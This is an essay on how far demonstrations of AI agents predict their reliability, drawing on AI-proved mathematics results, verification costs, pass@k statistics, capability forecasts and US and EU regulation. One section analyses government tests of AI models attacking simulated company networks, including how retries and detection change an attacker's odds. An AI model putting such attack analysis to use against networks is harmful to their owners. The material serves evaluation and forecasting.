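On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it made progress on about 9% of them. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

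The rate for complete solutions is lower. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved only special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed, which is roughly GPT-5.5's success rate on freelance projects. Yet the 372 included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics.

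One of them was a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks if an algorithm can decide whether any given equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the question for fractions stayed open until the model answered it.

Another result concerned the zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a thin, narrowing region. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this result, so it probably took far more computing than average.

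About six weeks later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, in a more general form. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that just one week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. That forecast was about nine years too late, an error as large as Musk's errors about self-driving cars but in the other direction.

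### Why the failures didn't matter

A wrong proof does little harm if someone notices the error. Mathematicians can now leave much of this checking to Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Once a proof passes, the number of failed attempts before it doesn't matter.

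About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics.

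Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only the errors people have found. One error can also invalidate several papers. The new proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, depends on two other new results from the same release.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that it is the statement people care about. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though Lean accepts it as well-formed. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong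 statement.

The gap appears in OpenAI's release. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said otherwise. In mid-November, mathematicians had still not run all the necessary tests on many of the papers, although Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

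Some proofs are also so long that checking them takes special equipment. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is longer still, at 17.4 million lines according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), but the Lean community has verified it.

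Checking ordinary papers is getting easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model verify their own results.

### What a verified success costs

Suppose each trial costs T, checking its result costs V, and each trial independently succeeds with probability p. The agent then needs 1/p trials on average for one success, so:

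expected cost per verified success = (T + V) / p

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. The range fits an earlier release of ten solved problems. OpenAI estimated that those cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 each, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

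OpenAI's average cost covers only the problems where the model got a result. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution, not counting the cost of checking. Failed attempts may have run for longer, which would raise these figures. Even so, the whole release may have cost about as much as OpenAI's earlier proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which took millions of dollars of computing.

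The formula gives the cost of solving some problem from a large set. Someone who needs one particular problem solved may do much worse, because if the model has no chance of solving that problem, more attempts won't help.

The cost of checking often decides whether an unreliable agent is worth using. In the table, a person would do the job for $1,000, and an agent costs $10 per trial. In the last column, each wrong result does $500 of harm before anyone finds it. The agent fails (1 − p)/p times on average for every success, which adds $500 × (1 − p)/p to the cost.

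| Success rate | Check costs $1 | Check costs $1,000 | Check costs $1, wrong results do $500 of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $110 | $10,100 | $4,610 |
| 50% | $22 | $2,020 | $522 |
| 90% | $12 | $1,122 | $68 |
| 99% | $11 | $1,020 | $16 |

With a $1 check, the agent is cheaper than a person at any success rate above 1.1%. When checking costs as much as doing the work, even an agent that always succeeds isn't worth using, because the owner pays $1,010 for a $1,000 job. The owner could save money by checking only some of the results, but would then accept some wrong ones.

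The more harm a wrong result does, the more often an agent has to succeed to beat a person. If each wrong result does $500 of harm, the agent has to succeed more than 34% of the time. If it does $100,000 of harm, as losing an important database might, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time. The same agent at the same price can therefore be worth using for one job but not for another.

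The person who runs the trials may also leave the checking to someone else. OpenAI decided how many papers to publish, but more than half of them had no Lean code, so mathematicians have to read those papers to find out whether they are correct. The paper on the zeta function alone has 199 pages.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

The day after the release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be exploiting "a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever", and complained that nobody knew the failure rate. OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had tried, which is more than most demo makers do, but its announcement didn't give the cost of the failures.

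Marcus is right that the release is weak evidence about work without a good checker. In the same month, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But the proofs are just as valuable despite this, and a forecaster who wanted to know when AI would solve famous problems didn't need evidence about office work.

Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including improving AI. The cost formula supports a narrower claim, that cheap tests make unreliable agents useful as long as the agents have some chance of success. But testing an AI training method can cost far more than running Lean.

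One success was enough to settle each of the October problems, but a correct result can take a long time to become useful. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

### Cyberattacks

An attacker also needs only one good attempt to break into a network, and can recognize the success without help. The victim bears most of the damage. An agent that usually fails can therefore still be dangerous.

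The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can attack simulated networks. One test is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

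The estimators for pass@k (at least one success in k trials) and pass^k (success in all k) give very different values for these ten attempts.

| Number of trials (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 71% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 92% | 0% |

A company that wanted an agent for equally long and difficult work on its own network would reject this one based on the last column. Someone judging how dangerous the model is should look at pass@k. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, at about 7% to 65%. But even at 7%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

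A model's failures in testing are less reassuring than they seem. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who also had ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, an evaluator would need about 5,800 trials without a single success.

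Few evaluators can run that many 20-hour attacks, so they also need to know how far the failed attempts got. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A model that often gets that far may need only a small improvement, or a little human help, to complete the attack.

### What limits an attacker's retries

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, and actions that would set off an alarm carried no penalty. In a real attack, a failure may lead the defenders to block the attacker or fix the weakness, and the model's provider may close the attacker's account.

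Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of ending the attack for good, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The chance of eventual success is then:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

An attacker who has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and is never detected will succeed eventually. If defenders have a 50% chance of shutting the attacker out after each failure, the chance of eventual success falls to 46%. If they have a 90% chance, it falls to 32%, just above the 30% for a single attempt. Good detection therefore brings pass@k back down towards pass@1.

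Detection helps less when the attacker has many targets. An agent with a 1% success rate that attacks 1,000 similar companies once each would break into about ten, even if every failure triggered an alarm. Those alarms make the other companies safer only if the first ones to notice the attack warn them in time. Computing costs limit the number of attempts, but an attacker who expects a large ransom can afford many.

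Defenders can use unreliable agents in the same way. A company can run an agent many times on a private copy of its software to look for weaknesses, then test each finding to confirm it. An agent that has to stop every attack on a live network has a much harder job, because one failure may let an attacker in.

### Choosing between pass@k and pass^k

A forecaster can choose the right measure by asking who a failed trial would harm and who can recognize a success. If failures do little harm to the person running the agent, and that person can recognize a success, pass@k is the better predictor of what will happen. If each failure harms a customer or the agent's owner, pass^k matters more. If the user can't tell good results from bad ones, extra attempts don't help, and pass@1 is the best predictor of whether any single result is good.

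| Work | Who bears the cost of a failed trial | Who can recognize a success | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | The company running the model | Lean, and a person who checks the statement | pass@k |
| Attacking a network | Mostly the victim, unless defenders detect the attacker | The attacker | pass@k |
| Writing a compiler with good tests | The developer, who loses time and computing | The tests, for the faults they cover | pass@k |
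| Refunding customers without review | The customer and the shop | Often only the customer, afterwards | pass^k |
| Writing a market analysis for a manager | The manager who acts on it | An expert, at nearly the cost of doing the work | pass@1 |

The forecaster also has to choose k. For pass@k, k is the number of attempts someone can make before they run out of money or time or are detected. For pass^k, k is the number of times the agent has to do the work without failing. An agent handling 1,000 refund requests a day for a shop would need a success rate of about 99.993% per request to have an even chance of getting through ten days without a mistake.

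## How much a forecaster should discount a demonstration

Few customers need ten days of refunds without a mistake, but almost all need more than one success. A forecaster who has just watched a demonstration therefore has to estimate both the agent's current success rate and how long it will take to become dependable at the task it demonstrated.

### From one success to a success rate

A forecaster who knows nothing about an agent might treat every success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The mean of this prior is 1/2.

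Suppose the maker ran a single trial and would have published it whatever happened. If the agent succeeds, high values of p become more plausible, and each value now gets a weight proportional to p. The mean rises to 2/3:

∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

Now suppose the maker ran n trials and planned to publish a success if there was one. Viewers learn only that the trials didn't all fail, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With that as the weight, the mean becomes:

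∫p[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] dp / ∫[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] dp = (n + 3) / (2(n + 2))

This gives 2/3 again for n = 1 and 0.54 for n = 10. As n grows, it falls towards 1/2, the forecaster's starting estimate.

A demo filmed from ten trials is far more useful to a forecaster if the maker reports how many succeeded. With a uniform prior, c successes in n trials give an expected success rate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). That is 0.17 for one success in ten trials and 0.92 for ten successes, although the film could be identical in both cases.

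Viewers rarely know how many trials the maker ran. A forecaster can average over several possible numbers, but should give the larger ones extra weight, because a maker who ran more trials was more likely to have a success to show. If the forecaster starts with a uniform prior on the agent's success rate and considers 1, 10 and 100 trials equally likely, seeing a success lowers the probability that there was only one trial from 33% to 21%, and the mean estimate of the success rate is 0.55. If the maker kept filming until the agent succeeded, the mean stays at 1/2.

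### Choosing a starting point

Even 0.54 would be much too high for many new agents. Cognition launched Devin with seven successful examples. Seven successes in seven unselected trials would give a mean estimated success rate of 89%, but Devin solved only 13.86% of its benchmark problems. At that rate, Cognition would have needed about 50 attempts to collect seven successes.

If a maker needs m successes to show and runs n trials, the mean estimate of the success rate is (n + m + 2)/(2(n + 2)). With seven successes needed and 50 trials run, that is 57%, still about four times the benchmark score. Most of the remaining error comes from the uniform prior, under which a 90% success rate is as likely as a 10% one.

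A better starting point is the record of similar agents on similar work. Devin succeeded at 3 of Answer.AI's 20 tasks, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. For a new agent on work like this, a forecaster could give the success rate p a prior density of 5(1 − p)⁴, which has a mean of one-sixth and makes low rates the most likely.

Forecasting the filmed task itself requires a different prior. On many tasks in METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed, so the last row of the table puts a third of the probability on p = 1, a third on p = 0 and spreads the rest evenly between 0 and 1.

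| Prior | Before the film | One unselected trial | A success from 10 takes | A success from unlimited takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All success rates equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Low success rates likeliest | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Always, never or mixed | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

In the last row, a demonstration is strong evidence even after unlimited takes, because one success shows that the agent does not always fail at the task. Nguyen and Fithian found that a high share of results in repeated runs were unanimous, which suggests that this row is often the most realistic one for a single task.

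If the maker tried twenty tasks once each and filmed one that worked, 0.89 is still a fair estimate for the filmed task. For a new task, though, the forecaster should set n to the number of tasks tried, which brings the estimate almost back to its starting value. All these estimates apply only to the set-up in the film, including any help off camera.

### From a first success to a date

Suppose an agent now succeeds half the time at the task in the film, so the task is as long as what METR calls the agent's 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, the 80% horizon would have to double about 2.5 times before agents succeeded at the task 80% of the time.

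Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for recent models, which makes the wait 9 months. At the older doubling time of 7 months, the wait is 17 months.

Higher success rates take longer to reach, and how much longer depends on the curve. The table shows how many doublings it takes to get from 50% to each higher rate, with the wait in brackets if each doubling takes 3.6 or 7 months.

| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve, with GPT-5's ratio | Falling failure rate |
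| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.6 (6 to 11 months) | 2.5 (9 to 17 months) | 2.7 (10 to 19 months) |
| 90% | 2.7 (10 to 19 months) | 3.9 (14 to 27 months) | 4.5 (16 to 32 months) |
| 99% | 6.1 (22 to 43 months) | 8.1 (29 to 57 months) | 10.2 (37 to 71 months) |

The first column of waits uses Toby Ord's half-life model, which Ord no longer favors. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which every model's failure rate falls as a task continues. The chance of success is then 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^k, where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k is about 0.6 for AI models. The half-life model is the case where k is 1.

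Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord gives an example where one curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the other's. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings of the horizon, or 16 to 30 months of progress, so nobody can currently predict to within a year when agents will reach 99% reliability.

The wait for 80% is less uncertain and can be partly checked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly an hour a year later. Horizons were doubling about every 4.3 months, so the calculation predicts a wait of about 11 months. But METR reads both horizons off fitted curves, so this comparison doesn't test the curves.

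An agent's first success at a task usually comes well before its success rate reaches 50%. If a company tries a task ten times with each new model and publishes a video as soon as one trial works, it has an even chance of getting its video from a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time. On GPT-5's curve, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.76, so going from 6.7% to 50% takes 4.7 doublings and going from 6.7% to 80% takes 7.1. Reaching 80% would then take 26 months at the fast pace and 50 at the slow one. The wait for 80% can therefore be well over a year longer if the video took ten trials than if it shows an agent that already works half the time.

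The pace a forecaster assumes should depend on the work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The 3.6-month figure is a reasonable guess for a coding task with good tests, but probably too fast for a market analysis.

### Whether the curve keeps its shape

These waits assume that the success curve moves towards longer tasks without changing shape, so the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon.

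METR expects roughly this, and some independent evidence supports it. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed Alexander Barry's finding that one slope shared by all models predicts held-out results better than a separate slope for each, on 11 of 12 measures. Ord also notes that k has changed little as models improved. Both results suggest that newer models are better at tasks of every length, but the results come mostly from software tasks that a program can score.

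The Princeton study suggests the opposite, because success rates rose faster than other measures of reliability. OpenAI's figures for delegated research show a similar pattern. From March to October 2026, the estimated 50% horizon more than doubled, to 2 hours 13 minutes, while the 80% horizon barely grew, to 16 minutes.

The dispute greatly affects forecasts. If OpenAI's 80% horizon grows as fast as its 50% horizon did from March to October, it will reach 2 hours 13 minutes in about 15 months. If it keeps growing at the rate it did over that period, it will take nearly five years. But if agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the five-year estimate would be about 19 months. The internal data are too imprecise to show that reliability is falling behind.

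### Sudden surges or a rising tide

The curve's steepness matters as much as whether it keeps its shape. If the curve is steep, a modest improvement can take a task from almost certain failure to almost certain success, whereas if it is shallow, tasks of every length improve together and more gradually.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a much wider range of work than METR. The researchers, from the MIT FutureTech group, took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in their jobs, and kept only those where a language model could plausibly save time. Models answered written examples of each task, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits.

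Across 41 models, 60% of answers met that standard. The success rate fell only slightly with task length, from 60% to 53.4% for a task ten times as long. The slope in METR's data is four times as steep, which would lower the rate from 60% to about 34% for the same increase in length.

Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length, which supports the assumption that the curve keeps its shape. The study still implies a very different wait for higher success rates. The task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks, but the curve is so shallow that each doubling adds little to the success rate.

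| Work | Doubling time | Doublings from 50% to 80% | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tasks, recent pace | 3.6 months | 2.5 | 9 months |
| METR's tasks, older pace | 7 months | 2.5 | 17 months |
| MIT FutureTech's tasks | 2.7 months | 17 | 46 months |

A short doubling time can therefore coincide with slow progress towards reliability, which is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. They estimate that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and they project that by 2030 models will produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time. They treat this as a fast scenario because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace.

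The conclusion in MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) that surges are the exception is too strong for agents, because the study didn't test any. Each model got all the information it needed in one prompt and wrote an answer of up to 700 words, without opening files, using software or talking to anyone. Reducing a long job to a short written answer may remove many of the steps at which an agent would fail.

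The ratings may also flatten the curve. If experienced workers reject one good answer in five as a matter of taste, even a perfect model can't score above 80%. The range of occupations alone can't explain the shallow slope, since the slope was nearly as shallow for computing and mathematical jobs as it was overall. Mertens and colleagues also considered errors in the reported task times, but the times would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR.

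One experiment could settle much of the dispute within a year. Researchers would choose 100 tasks on which a current agent succeeds about half the time on average, keep them private, and test the best agent available nine months later with the same scaffold and graders. METR's curve predicts a success rate of about 80% at the recent pace and 67% at the older one, while MIT FutureTech's predicts 57%. With 100 tasks, the margin of error would be about 10 points or less, small enough to distinguish 80% from 57%. Repeating each task several times would also show whether the gains came from tasks that the newer agent completes every time.

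### How earlier forecasts about agents turned out

Musk's robotaxi forecasts were years too early, but forecasts about software agents have been wrong in both directions.

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Coding agents became common in 2025, and by the end of the year customers were merging about two-thirds of Devin's proposed code changes. But even the best agents failed at almost all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Altman was arguably right if joining the workforce means helping programmers write more code, but too early if it means doing a worker's job. Because he wrote only that agents "might" join, his forecast could not be proved wrong in either case.

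After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that METR's 50% horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. That forecast turned out too low. Starting from GPT-5's result on METR's enlarged set of tasks, that rate would have given about seven and a half hours in February 2026 and 24 hours in late November. The actual figure was about 12 hours in February and about 40 hours in late November, if the work week reported for November refers to 50% success.

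The AI safety group Redwood Research changed its mind in 2026. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten the group's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then beat them again.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, revised a forecast even faster. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. In March, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

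The November result of about 40 hours is above her January median and close to the top of her range. She had given a 20% chance to anything higher, so the January forecast was reasonable. The March forecast now looks too high, because getting from 40 to 100 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the recent pace. It could still prove right if METR's tests of the newest models show a large jump.

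Cotra had good reasons to be cautious about Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and few of the tasks were that long. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. She also cited the agent-built browser and C compiler as signs that agents could do much longer work given very precise instructions. Those projects were good evidence of that, but weaker evidence about METR's tasks, which leave more for the agent to decide.

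Forecasters revised their forecasts again after METR's assessment of Anthropic in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that they should expect faster progress but worries that some are overreacting. He argues that they should have made many of these changes months earlier, using what AI companies had already published.

The forecasts that predicted dates that were too early, from Musk and Altman, were about whole services or jobs. Most of those that predicted dates that were too late were about tasks a computer can check, including the forecasts that put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. This set of forecasts is too small and unrepresentative to give an average error, but it suggests asking what kind of work a forecast covers before deciding which way to adjust it.

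### Turning a demonstration into a question

Nobody can score Altman's forecast because he didn't define its terms. A question is resolvable if people who disagree about AI would still agree on the answer once the date arrives.

If a company released a film in December 2026 of its agent completing a freelance programming job, much as Cognition did in 2024, a forecaster might ask whether agents will soon be able to do freelance programming. That question is vague. A more useful version is "Will an agent on public sale succeed in at least 80% of trials on a random sample of freelance programming jobs by December 31, 2027?" This version still needs rules for deciding the answer.

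| Part of the question | Rule | Problem it avoids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 100 jobs, drawn at random from all programming jobs worth up to $1,000 on a named website in September 2027 | The maker picks jobs that suit the agent |
| Agent | A version already on sale before the draw, with its standard scaffold | The maker adjusts the agent to the sample |
| Trials | Three per job, with every trial counted and crashes treated as failures | The maker reports only the best take |
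| Permitted help | The client's full advertisement and files, with no human messages during the trial | Someone rewrites the request or steers the agent |
| Limits | $100 and 24 hours per trial | The agent succeeds at a cost no client would pay |
| Success | Two experienced programmers, who don't know who did the work, agree that it meets the advertisement | The maker grades its own agent |
| Threshold | At least 240 of the 300 trials succeed | People argue about what "able to" means |
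| Date | Testers publish results by December 31, 2027, or the question is void | A missing test counts as a failure |

The sample is large enough to give a clear answer in most cases. If the agent gets the same result in all three trials of each job, the 300 trials estimate its average success rate no better than 100 would, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Even then, an agent with a true success rate of 90% would almost always pass, one at 70% would pass only about 2% of the time, and one at exactly 80% would pass about half the time. A client who needs dependable work could add a second question about the share of jobs that succeed in all three trials.

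If a task only has to be done once, the forecasting question should be whether an AI system will succeed at least once. For example, "Will an AI system produce a Lean proof of this theorem by this date?" needs an agreed formal statement of the theorem and a deadline, but no minimum success rate.

A forecast for the freelance question should start from the closest measured rate, the best result on the Remote Labor Index, which rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months. If the odds of success keep growing at that pace, the rate will be about 79% a year after the last measurement. At half the pace it will be 46%, and at the pace MIT FutureTech found for written tasks it will be 21%. Only the first figure is close to the threshold, so a forecaster who considers all three plausible should put the probability of reaching it well below half. Programming jobs may be easier for agents than the index's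 mix of design, video and architecture, which is a reason to raise that estimate somewhat.

The film hardly changes this forecast. With the prior that favors low success rates, a success from ten takes raises the estimate from 17% to 22%, as much as about six weeks of progress at the index's recent pace would.

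## What governments can ask for instead of a demonstration

Forecasters rely on the evidence companies publish, but governments can demand more because they write test standards, enforce advertising law, regulate AI developers and buy a lot of software. US rules still rarely require a company to show how often its agent succeeds, so an agency that wants this evidence usually has to ask for it in a contract.

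### Test standards

On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software scores an AI system's work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. The advice is mainly for technical staff, but NIST hopes it will also inform government and company purchases.

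Following the draft is voluntary, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version. In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US and the EU, issued guidance (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*) that still links to the draft. An incomplete list of news from NIST's AI center in early December shows no final version either.

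Members of the Princeton reliability group sent NIST their suggestions in March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft treats the number of trials per task as a setting, which evaluators choose by weighing cost against uncertainty. The group asked for several changes:

- Evaluators should always run each task several times. The group's own study used five runs.
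- They should vary the wording of requests, the format of data and the faults that an agent meets.
- They should report reliability separately from accuracy, and publish records of what the agent did.
- They shouldn't present the result of a single run as proof of a reliable ability.

These changes would make a benchmark report much more useful to a buyer. But five runs of a task are too few to show that an agent can do it reliably, because an agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all five 59% of the time. NIST should also ask for the share of tasks that the agent completed in every run, since an agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent in Princeton's score.

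NIST's open research questions include how to distinguish best- or worst-case performance from average reliability. Repeated trials partly answer this, but they don't show whether benchmark results carry over to other work.

In November 2026, NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. SI is short for super intelligence, and uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. An uplift study can help an agency choose an assistant for its staff, but it won't show whether the assistant could work alone.

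### What advertising and fraud law can reach

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, charged the company with deception. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had not tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check its legal features. Its website also displayed praise credited to the Los Angeles Times, but FTC commissioner Ferguson pointed out that the quote came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosts.

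DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC approved the final order 5–0 on January 16, 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also can't advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

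The FTC's complaint against DoNotPay relied heavily on the missing tests, so the agency didn't need to measure how often the "robot lawyer" was wrong. The same reasoning would apply to a company that advertised an agent as a replacement for an accountant without testing it against one. But the order binds only DoNotPay, and it came more than a year after the last of those subscriptions.

In the second case, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud in 2025. They accuse him of misleading investors about Nate's use of its own AI (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Nate had raised $40 million (CBS News, *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*). Its app was supposed to complete online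 purchases automatically, but prosecutors allege that call center workers in the Philippines completed them by hand. The indictment put the automation rate at "effectively zero" (Inside Retail, *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*). Prosecutors have to prove these allegations in court.

If the allegations are true, a customer could have received the right goods through Nate in a demonstration and in every one of a thousand repeated trials. A success rate is evidence about an AI agent only if the tester knows that an agent did the work.

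Newer FTC cases also concern what companies claimed. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general writing. It also sued Air AI, a seller of AI phone agents, that year, mainly over claims about earnings and refunds.

Suppose a company tries its agent on 50 jobs, succeeds at seven and publishes videos of those seven, saying only that the agent did them. The DoNotPay order and the charges against Saniger offer no clear way to challenge such a launch, because the company's statement is true and makes no claim about other jobs.

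Advertising law can apply to misleading demos, since an advertisement can deceive through what it implies or leaves out. In 1965 the US Supreme Court sided with the FTC against Colgate-Palmolive, whose commercial seemed to show a razor shaving sandpaper softened with the company's cream. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered in sand. The Court held that using an undisclosed prop as proof was deceptive, even if the cream could do what the commercial claimed. An AI company that presents a mock-up as a live test takes a similar risk. A genuine run is harder to challenge, because the FTC would have to argue that viewers took it as typical.

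Under the FTC's guides on endorsements, an advertiser that features a customer with unusually good results may have to disclose what customers can generally expect. A similar rule for agents could require any company that advertises with a demonstration to state how many tasks and trials it attempted and how many succeeded.

### What AI laws require

The main US state laws on advanced AI are about severe risks, such as a model helping someone cause mass casualties. They don't require evidence that an agent can do ordinary work.

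| Law | Start | Main duties | Evidence of reliability in ordinary work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, with reports due within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |
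| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Originally August 2026 for most high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes, but only for high-risk systems and with no minimum success rate |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York date and deadline, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois audit date. The Illinois audits could eventually produce experienced outside testers, but a developer could pass an audit while selling an agent that fails half its tasks.

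Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a reliability requirement. It requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lives, and their makers have to state the level of accuracy in the instructions. These systems include AI that employers use to choose staff and that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. But the law doesn't set a number of test runs, and it doesn't cover most coding or shopping agents. The EU has also moved to postpone the requirement for most high-risk systems to December 2027.

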